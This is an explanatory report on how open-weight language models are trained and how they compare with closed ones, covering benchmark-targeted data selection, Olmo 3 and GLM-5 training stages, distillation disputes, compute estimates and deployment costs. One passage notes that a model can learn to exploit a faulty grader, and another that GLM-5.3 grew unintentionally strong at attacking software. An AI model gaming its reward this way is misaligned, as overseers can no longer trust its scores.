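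To measure how much compute BETR saves, the researchers trained more than 500 models with budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. For each dataset, they fitted curves that predict benchmark scores from model size and number of tokens, then used the curves to compare the compute needed to reach the same score. Training on data chosen by DCLM-Baseline's classifier took 2.1 times as much compute as training on data chosen by BETR, and training on unfiltered data took 4.7 times as much. The 2.1 figure combines results of 1.8 on the DCLM pool and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. Both pools had already been through rules like those of RefinedWeb, so the "unfiltered" data was not the raw web.

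### What a compute multiplier buys

Suppose a developer trains a model on BETR's selection with 10²² FLOP. Reaching the same average score would take 2.1 × 10²² FLOP with DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 × 10²² FLOP with unfiltered text. If the first run took 30 days, the others would take 63 and 141 days on the same chips.

The saving also affects the size of the model. A common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a training budget is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with C ≈ 6ND, this gives three models that should perform about equally well:

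| Training text | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETR | 1.0 × 10²² | 9.1 billion | 183 billion |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1 × 10²² | 13.2 billion | 265 billion |
| Unfiltered | 4.7 × 10²² | 19.8 billion | 396 billion |

The BETR model is less than half the size of the one trained on unfiltered text, so it is also cheaper to run and fits on a smaller computer.

A large multiplier can correspond to a small difference in scores. In a bigger test, which trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from the DCLM pool (about 6 × 10²² FLOP), BETR averaged 66.5% on its ten target benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for DCLM-Baseline and 63.3% for unfiltered text. Scores rise slowly with compute, so DCLM-Baseline would need much more compute to make up the 1.7 points.

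The gain also varies by skill. On Nemotron-CC, the multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 for the easier ARC science questions, 5.2 for MMLU, and only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. A filter can find the particular documents where science facts are concentrated, but almost any text provides practice with pronouns.

These multipliers may not hold for the largest models. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's takes about 600 times as much compute as the biggest BETR test. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is also only 630 billion tokens, so training on 15 trillion would take about 24 passes through it, and earlier research suggests that repetition brings diminishing returns after about four. The Apple researchers tested only English text and didn't check whether the gains survive post-training.

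### How selecting for benchmarks narrows a model

BETR can produce lopsided models. When the researchers selected text for HellaSwag alone, the model scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Selecting for MMLU alone gave 53.0% on MMLU. Selecting for all ten benchmarks together gave a more balanced model, which scored 59.9% on HellaSwag and 48.9% on MMLU.

Ten benchmarks are still too few to represent general ability. The researchers also tested their larger models on 39 other benchmarks. The model trained on text selected for the original ten beat DCLM-Baseline by 1.7 points on those ten, but scored 44.2% on the other 39, against 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline. When they selected text for the 39 instead, the model scored 46.4% on those and 65.0% on the original ten, about level with DCLM-Baseline on both. Targeting more benchmarks seems to help, because scores on benchmarks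 outside the selection barely changed as the number of targets went from one to five, but rose steadily after that.

This could be one reason open-weight models trail closed ones by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. Selecting pretraining text to raise scores on public benchmarks would produce this pattern even if no test questions leaked into the data. But nobody outside these companies knows how much each of them does this, and developers of closed models can do it too.

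*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a project with members from Alibaba's Qwen team, chooses text throughout training instead of filtering it once beforehand. At each step, it estimates how each text in a batch of candidates would change the model's weights, and favours those whose effect is closest to that of training on a small set of benchmark-like web pages. This adds 4.7% to the compute. On FineWeb, it beat random selection by an average of 2.2 points on ten benchmarks, and a model trained on 30 billion tokens chosen this way beat one trained on 200 billion tokens without selection. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Because the method also targets benchmark-like text, it may narrow models' abilities, as BETR can.

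### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the pretraining text at all. They looked for the lowest loss a model can reach by training on a given pool of text with unlimited compute. Because testing this on the whole web would take too much compute, they used random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the DCLM pool. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on these samples and on filtered versions of them, going through the same text many times. They then measured the loss on three other datasets: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of AI-written texts.

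As compute increased, the raw crawl went from the worst choice to the best. On the smallest sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the raw crawl than with any of the five filters in the table above. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better with the raw crawl than with four of those filters.

Raw text still did better when Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. The first comparison may have put DCLM-Baseline at a disadvantage, because only about 14 million of its tokens were left from a sample of 670 million. They also added web pages with their words in random order. These pages hurt the smallest model but eventually helped one with 330 million parameters, as long as they didn't outweigh the real text too heavily. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still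 has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough model can learn from that.

A model will, however, learn a false statement that appears often in its training text, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France. Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and found that at least ten times as many supported the right answer as contradicted it. This was a small check, and the crawled text dates from before 2023, so it contains little of the AI-written text that has since spread across the web.

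The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the size of the pool. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample before the raw text beat RefinedWeb, but about ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. Extending the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that the raw crawl will beat RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They estimate that the largest pretraining run so far used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one two-thousandth of that.

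At 10³⁰ FLOP and 600 tokens per parameter, one of the paper's ratios, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and train on the entire crawl about 42 times. The projection also extrapolates from a pool of 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger. It is good evidence that filtering helps less as compute grows, but weak evidence about how much compute it would take for filtering to stop helping.

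### How much text to keep

BETR and the Bitter Lesson study seem to contradict each other because they deal with different situations. In BETR, compute was limited and there was more text than the model could be trained on, so including a poor page meant leaving out a good one. In the Bitter Lesson study, Mohri and colleagues had a limited amount of text and let compute grow. Once a model has been through the good pages many times, it can learn more from a mediocre page it hasn't seen than from repeating a good one.

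The BETR researchers saw the same shift in their own data. They trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC. The top 3% worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 10% at around 10²², and their curves project that the top 30% will work best at 10²³. They summarise this in a formula for the best percentage to keep, F, at a training compute of C:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

By this formula, 10,000 times as much compute means keeping ten times as much text. The share to keep is about 4% at 10²⁰ FLOP, 13% at 10²² and 22% at 10²³, close to the best of the four shares tested.

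If the formula is extended further, BETR would keep all of the text at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Its multiplier over unfiltered text would then be 1. The researchers warn that a different curve may fit better at that scale, so this point could come at much higher compute. Even so, the 4.7-fold saving probably doesn't carry over to the largest models.

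Keeping 100% of Nemotron-CC still leaves out the spam and gibberish that simple rules catch. Mohri and colleagues' figure of 10³⁰ FLOP is for dropping those rules as well. Together, the two projections suggest that today's largest training runs should keep most of the text that passes basic rules, and that selecting only the top few per cent suits much smaller runs. Developers can also use the broad selection for most of pretraining and save the best text for midtraining.

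Small models are an exception, even when they train on a lot of text. When the BETR researchers held the model's size fixed and only added tokens, the best share of text to keep rose much more slowly. On the largest sample in Mohri and colleagues' tests, a model with 80 million parameters never did better with the raw crawl than with filtered text, however long it trained. Careful selection will therefore probably remain most valuable for models small enough to run on people's own computers, and for developers who can't afford the largest training runs.

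## Later training data and learning from stronger models

Most of a model's training tokens are used in pretraining, but developers choose the data for later stages much more carefully. Commercial developers rarely publish that data. The best worked example is Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every training stage, and anyone can download the data.

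The institute pretrained the larger version of Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens and midtrained it on a mix of 100 billion. It then used another 100 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents, to raise the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. The work took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips from the start of pretraining to the last tests, including a day and a half for midtraining. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $2.75 million.

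### A midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens

The researchers collected a pool of 2.19 trillion tokens for midtraining and used about 5% of it:

| Kind of data | Pool (billion tokens) | Used (billion tokens) | Share of pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1,325 | 27.4 | 2% |
| Questions and answers | 513 | 13.9 | 3% |
| Scientific PDFs | 240 | 5.0 | 2% |
| Code | 40 | 20.0 | 50% |
| Worked examples of reasoning | 38 | 8.3 | 22% |
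| Mathematics | 21 | 19.2 | 90% |
| Instructions with answers | 18 | 6.1 | 33% |

The researchers used nearly all their mathematics data but only a fiftieth of their web pages. Web pages were still the largest group, because the researchers didn't want the mix to differ too much from the pretraining text.

Nearly 58 billion of the 100 billion tokens are synthetic, which mostly means a language model wrote or rewrote them. For one mathematics dataset, the team generated 100 similar problems for each of 7,500 problems from the training set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. It then added Python solutions and conversations about those solutions. For another dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned posts and comments from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. The reasoning examples include puzzles whose answers a short program can check, so the team could throw out every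 example with a wrong answer.

### Testing candidate datasets

To test a dataset, the researchers took a partly trained model and trained it further on 5 billion tokens of the new data mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared the result with the same model after 10 billion tokens of web text alone. These tests take little enough compute to run many times. For mathematics, the team tried 25 sources in 80 runs and kept five.

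Most datasets helped with some skills and hurt others. The Reddit questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6% to 58.8% but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 22.4% to 21.2%. Two of the new reasoning datasets together raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 7.9% to 19.5% but lowered the MMLU score from 55.2% to 53.7%.

Datasets that work well alone may not work well together, so the team also ran five rounds of tests with complete 100-billion-token mixes. It briefly fine-tuned the resulting models as assistants to see whether the gains would last. Between the first round and the fifth, the average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the mathematics score from 47.4 to 57.1. Two deliberately lopsided mixes showed what the final mix gives up:

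| Mix | Mathematics | Code | Non-science multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 |
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 |

The team also searched the mix for benchmark questions. Some popular public datasets contained complete test or validation sets. Removing them lowered scores on some benchmarks, such as DROP, a reading test. But on GSM8K, which had leaked completely, the model did better without the leaked questions, probably because their format differed from the real test's.

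For the final model, the institute ran midtraining twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. The mathematics score rose from 48.4 after pretraining to 69.7, the code score from 29.8 to 39.7, and MMLU from 71.7% to 76.9%. The two runs together used less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining.

These gains probably overstate the improvement in general ability, because the researchers chose the data with the same benchmarks in mind. They held out a few other benchmarks until the model was finished. In mathematics, Olmo 3 trails Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B by 3 points on the tests used during development (61.9 to 64.7), but by 11 on the one held-out test (29.6 to 40.7). In coding, the gap grows from 9 points to 18.

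### Three stages of post-training

Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, went through three stages of post-training. In the first, the team fine-tuned the model on about 2.25 million examples that give a chain of reasoning before the answer. Two open-weight reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of these answers. The team removed incomplete answers, as well as wrong answers where a program could check the result.

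The second stage used 200,000 pairs of answers, each with a better answer from Qwen3 32B and a worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Training made the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. When the team fine-tuned Olmo on more of Qwen3 32B's answers alone, Olmo got worse. It had apparently learned what it could from imitating those answers, but it could still learn from how better answers differed from worse ones.

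The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. The model answers each prompt several times. A program checks the mathematics, runs the code or tests whether the answer follows the instructions, while another language model grades the chat. The training method builds on GRPO, which DeepSeek published in 2024. It compares each attempt with the average for the same prompt:

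advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts get an advantage of 0.75, and training makes them more probable. The others get −0.25 and become less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

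After the first release, the institute continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1. The scores, in per cent, show what each stage added:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Answer pairs | Reinforcement learning | 21 more days (Olmo 3.1) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
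| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |

The later training stages greatly improved skills that a program can check but hardly changed the model's knowledge. Olmo 3.1 beats Qwen3 32B at competition mathematics and following instructions but trails it in programming and knowledge. Olmo's base model was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen's.

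Olmo 3 is far from the frontier, though. The main comparison in *Olmo 3* includes no closed models, but GPQA scores allow a rough comparison with them. Olmo 3.1 scores about 57% on GPQA. On GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hardest subset, GLM-5.3 scores 92% and Google's closed Gemini 3.7 Flash scores higher.

### What Zhipu and Moonshot disclose

The companies behind the strongest open-weight models describe their methods but don't release their training data. Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), covers a model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. Zhipu trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens. It used about 1.55 trillion of these for midtraining, 15 times as many as in Olmo's midtraining mix. The midtraining had three stages, with texts of up to 32,000, 128,000 and finally 200,000 tokens. Its data includes about 10 million pairs of a reported software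 problem and the code change that fixed it, along with the relevant files.

For reinforcement learning, Zhipu turned such pairs into more than 10,000 environments, which are simulated workspaces where a model can attempt a task and a program can score it. Software installs the project as it was before the fix and identifies two sets of tests: those that fail before the fix and pass afterwards, and those that pass both times, which catch solutions that break something else. The model reads the problem, edits the code and runs commands, and its reward depends on the tests. Zhipu also built thousands of command-line tasks, and search questions drawn from more than two million web pages. It dropped any search question that a model without tools answered at least once in eight attempts.

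In Zhipu's own comparison on eight benchmarks, GLM-5 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5 scores 146.6, below Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 and GPT-5.2 at 153.7.

Zhipu later improved its model substantially without any new pretraining. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu produced GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of environments. Zhipu's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 53 to 60 within about two months, matching Kimi K3 and coming close to closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol (61) and Claude Opus 5 (63). GLM-5.3 remained weaker at recalling facts, which fits the pattern in Olmo's scores.

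Zhipu needed more training environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Zhipu built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and used it only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Without such checks, a model can learn to exploit a faulty grader instead of solving the task. Even sound rewards can have side effects. GLM-5.3, for example, became much better at attacking software than Zhipu had intended.

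Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, from July 2025, describes two further uses of synthetic data. Moonshot had a language model rewrite good texts in different styles and from different perspectives, so that Kimi could be trained on the same facts several times without memorising the same sentences. Moonshot also generated practice tasks with simulated users and software tools, and kept the attempts that met a set of criteria. Rewriting is useful to a developer that has run out of good text, but any mistake in a rewritten text becomes training data too.

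### How distillation works

Much of this synthetic data comes from other companies' models. Even the fully open Olmo 3 was trained on text from GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher) is called distillation.

The simplest kind of distillation needs only the teacher's text. The developer collects prompts for the skills it wants the student to learn, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if it is available. It then removes bad answers, for instance by testing any code they contain, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student learns to predict the teacher's text token by token, as it learned to predict web pages.

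A developer that can run the teacher itself can get more out of it. In the last stage of GLM-5's training, the student writes an answer, and both models calculate how probable each token in it was. Each token then gets a score:

score = log(p_teacher / p_student)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 20%, the score is log(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it only 5%, the score is about −1.4, and training makes the token less probable. The student gets feedback on every token of its own answer instead of one reward at the end. Zhipu used earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers to recover skills that the model had partly lost in later stages. Companies can rarely do this with a competitor's closed model, because an API normally doesn't reveal the necessary probabilities.

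A closed model can also help select training problems, without writing any training text. For GLM-5, Zhipu selected mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. This left problems that were hard but solvable, which reinforcement learning needs. Whether this counts as distillation depends on how broadly one defines the term.

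### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation saves the developer of a student model much of the work of discovery. A closed developer may have spent months finding out how to train a model to plan a long coding task, while a competitor can start from thousands of finished examples. Ettinger and colleagues think distillation from Alibaba's largest Qwen model is the main reason the small Qwen3 models have more knowledge than Olmo 3 7B.

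A model trained on a stronger model's answers learns only what those answers contain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason why Kimi K3 nearly matches closed models on general tests but does far worse at developing software exploits. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it.

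This fits the results, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 less on such tasks. GLM-5.3 did much better at exploits after Zhipu added training environments that rewarded finding security flaws. A teacher model's filters therefore can't stop a developer from training a skill with tasks it builds itself.

Imitation can also stop working before the student has caught up, as it did when training on more of Qwen3 32B's answers made Olmo 3 worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because the model can find solutions that no teacher has shown it. A developer with good graders and enough chips will therefore depend less on a teacher over time.

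### The accusations against Moonshot

Developers of closed models object to distillation because it lets a competitor benefit from their research without paying for it, and then give the resulting model away. Their terms of service generally forbid using a model's outputs to train a competing one. Distillation doesn't copy the model's weights, so the dispute is mostly about competitors breaking these terms and hiding who is sending the requests.

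The US government took up the complaint in July 2026, shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal system for distilling American models on a large scale. He called such covert distillation a way of stealing American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". According to The Decoder, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable and had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which are under US export controls.

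Neither article gives enough evidence for an outsider to work out how much of Kimi K3's training data came from Claude. Claude Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Pretraining a model that large takes longer than five weeks, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last part of the training. Answers from older Claude models could have been used earlier.

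Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that Kimi K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". His view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit from a ban on distilled competitors. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, also thinks people overstate distillation's effect, and expects it to matter less as training methods change. The investment firm Sequoia Capital credits Chinese companies with excellent researchers, strong base models and substantial compute, but argues that distillation helps them close the last and most expensive part of the gap.

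Ball and Lambert are probably right that distillation isn't the main explanation. GLM-5.3 reached about the same level as Kimi K3 largely through practice in environments, and a model can learn from such practice only if it is already good enough to succeed sometimes. Distillation may still have saved Moonshot weeks or months, which matters when the lag is only three to six months.

### A tenth of the compute

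Open-weight developers have stayed this close with far less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch also estimates the training compute of individual models:

| Model | Released | Weights | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
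| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | open | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with about one eleventh of the compute, 173 days later. Some of this reduction comes from general progress in training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about sixfold a year. Over 173 days, that would be a factor of 2.3, which leaves a factor of about 5 to explain. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also leaves about 5.

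Some of that remaining factor may come from errors in the compute estimates. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, and outsiders have overestimated closed models' compute before. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's recent models were typically too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026) adds in a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The strongest models, such as Fable 5, may still have taken more. If GPT-5 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the unexplained factor would be about 2.

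The figures also leave out compute that helped a model indirectly. A developer runs many experiments before the final training run and learns from those that other companies publish. A student model also benefits from the compute that went into its teacher.

### Data, architecture, reinforcement learning and know-how

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities, though he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research. Algorithmic progress in this sense covers almost everything except using more compute, and usually includes better data. This supports the view that a company with fewer chips can stay close, but it doesn't show how much of that progress comes from data.

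Better selection of web text probably explains only a small part of the catching-up. The best measured multiplier over an already good public dataset was 2.1, on models far smaller than Kimi, and closed developers filter their text too. Open-weight developers have also trained on more data per active parameter, with the ratio growing 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. GLM-5 was trained on about 710 tokens per active parameter, compared with the 20 or so that make the best use of a training budget. Training a smaller model on more data makes it cheaper to run but doesn't save training compute.

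Changes in architecture, such as mixture-of-experts designs, have saved compute more directly. GLM-5 combines such a design with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which compares each token with a selection of relevant earlier tokens rather than all of them. Zhipu reports that this cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in long texts. Closed developers may well use similar designs, so architecture better explains how open developers keep costs low than how they catch up.

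Reinforcement learning has had a larger effect on scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists several models with almost the same pretraining loss but very different scores on a capability index called AECI. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, which means better pretraining, but scored only 137. Some of o1's and o3's advantage comes from the extra computation they use to reason about an answer, but they learned to reason that way in post-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise finds that the best ECI scores began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

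The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is much larger than the average 8-point ECI gap between open-weight and closed models, if the two indexes have similar scales (they give similar scores to the same models). A developer that finds a good post-training recipe can therefore make up for much of the pretraining its model lacks. Post-training data consists mainly of tasks, environments and graders, and much of the recent effort has gone into them. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap is shrinking because much of the progress now comes from training that developers do after a model's release. GLM-5.3 is a clear example, but it had both more environments and more training, so it doesn't separate the effect of data from that of reinforcement learning.

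Published know-how helps with all of this. DeepSeek used 944 billion tokens to adapt its own model to sparse attention, while Zhipu needed only 20 billion to do the same for GLM-5. Both Zhipu and the Allen Institute built their reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's GRPO, and both used DCLM's approach to choosing web text. Closed developers publish less, but competitors can still see from their products what is possible. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance, such as reasoning models, and others work out how it did so and catch up. If they are right, better data and distillation mainly help others catch up faster, and an open-weight developer would have to make the next such advance itself to take the lead.

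## What broad access makes possible

A model that trails the frontier by three to six months can still be the better choice for someone who needs to keep data private, cut costs or rely on the same model for years. Having the weights helps with all three, though sometimes only for people with enough money or skill.

### Keeping sensitive data in-house

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can process patient notes without sending them to the model's developer. If it sends them to a closed model, it depends on the developer's rules for storing them, and those rules can change. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so its staff could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this policy has "real costs for us with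 customers".

This benefit depends on where the model runs. If a hosting company runs the open-weight model for the hospital, the notes still leave the hospital's own systems. The hospital can at least choose among several hosts, perhaps including one in its own country.

Small models make in-house use affordable. Dubach reports in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, from February 2026, runs on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Local use leaves no public trace, so it is hard to know how many organisations run models this way. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models in general. The argument for private hosting therefore rests more on how the technology works than on measured results.

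### The hardware bill for the largest models

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 20 chips. Servers usually have eight chips each, so running the model means renting three servers, or 24 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate used to calculate Olmo 3's training costs, that is $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month, not including staff.

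Most organisations would pay less by using a hosting company, which spreads the cost of its chips over many customers. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and would fit on two such servers at one byte per parameter, which would cost about $23,000 a month to rent. In spring 2026, hosts were charging $2.30 per million tokens of GLM-5's output, so the same money would buy about 10 billion tokens. To break even, an organisation would have to generate almost 3,900 tokens a second, day and night (somewhat fewer if it also counts the text it sends in). A single hospital will rarely need that much, so it would run a model this large itself for privacy or control rather than to save money.

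For heavy users, renting servers to run an open-weight model can cost less than using a closed model's API. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a project that uses AI agents to translate mathematics books into a form that Lean, a proof checker, can verify. One 13-hour run through a closed model's API cost about $1,300. A month at that rate would cost about $70,000, twice the rent for the Kimi K3 servers. Personal subscriptions cost the team only $1,200 a month, but they have usage limits, and the low prices may not last. The team is now trying a self-hosted open-weight agent. In a first test on the opening of a probability textbook, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both produced substantial proofs that Lean accepted.

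### Adapting a model to a language or trade

General models tend to do best on subjects that are common in their training data. A tax office in a small country, though, may need a model that knows the local language, forms and law. It can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own past cases and keep control of both the cases and the finished model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that countries outside the West are adopting open models partly because they are cheap to adapt in this way, but it gives no measurements.

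A small fine-tuning dataset can change a model's behaviour a lot, for better or worse. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models could tell if a German text was written by a person or an AI. In one experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a set of fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on students' chat messages it now tended to get the answer backwards. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on one kind of document should test it on every other kind it will handle.

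Fine-tuners mostly start from Chinese models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. The share of new fine-tuned versions based on Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. One likely reason is that Qwen comes in many sizes, including several that run on modest hardware.

### Competition among hosts

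Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model if the licence allows it. Because every host starts with the same weights, hosts compete mainly on price, speed and reliability. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers a single interface to hundreds of models, makes switching between hosts easy. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), when several hosts offer the same model, OpenRouter can send each request to the cheapest or fastest one. A few closed models also have more than one host, but only hosts chosen by the model's developer. Moonshot's requirement that large hosts sign a separate agreement may weaken competition among hosts of its models.

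Open-weight models are much cheaper to use than closed ones. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) introduces a working paper by Nagle and Daniel Yue that compares the two using OpenRouter's data. MIT Sloan reports that the paper found open models had about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to use. Competition among hosts probably explains only part of this price difference. Developers of closed models also charge for research that hosts of open models don't pay for, and many open-weight models take less computation to run.

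### What a cancer test cost to run

A study of cancer treatment decisions shows what users lose by choosing a cheaper model. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight and four closed models on 2,005 decisions, including 1,586 from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres. For each question, the model read a description of a patient at some point in a guideline and had to give the next step. This could mean choosing between two permitted chemotherapy combinations or recognising that the patient first needed a genetic test.

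A program without any language model in it marked every answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. Cancer specialists checked a sample and agreed with 93% of the marks. The main score is the share of guideline questions that a model got fully right:

| Model | Weights | Guideline score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 0.372 | $20.68 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | 0.325 | $3.73 |
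| GLM-5 | open | 0.322 | $2.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 0.302 | $38.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 0.277 | $10.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | closed | 0.158 | $16.03 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was significantly better than GLM-5.1 but cost 5.5 times as much. Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of one more correct answer:

extra cost per extra correct answer = (difference in cost per question) / (difference in score)

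Averaged over the 2,005 questions, Claude cost about 1.03 cents per question and GLM-5.1 about 0.19 cents. Dividing the 0.84-cent difference by the 0.047 difference in score gives about 18 cents per extra correct answer. A clinic should pay that, because a doctor would have to check every answer from either model anyway, and two minutes of a specialist's time costs far more than either model. Both models got fewer than 40% of the guideline questions fully right.

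The answer can change for long tasks. Suppose an agent's task costs $10 with the cheaper model and $55 with the better one, and the success rates again differ by 0.047. Each extra success would then cost about $960, which may still be worth paying for an important piece of software, but not for sorting routine complaints.

The score also doesn't reflect how serious the mistakes are. On about 21% of the guideline questions, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended going ahead when they should have stopped for more information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The rate for the other seven models was 4% to 8%. The remaining 419 questions came from published reports on patients with colorectal cancer, and the program compared each model's choice of drugs with what the patient's doctors had given. GLM-5.1 scored highest on these questions, with 0.338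 against 0.280 for Claude, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Claude had the highest rate of recommending a drug that the patient should not have received, at 6%. These results are harder to interpret because doctors tend to publish unusual cases and their choice of drugs wasn't necessarily the best.

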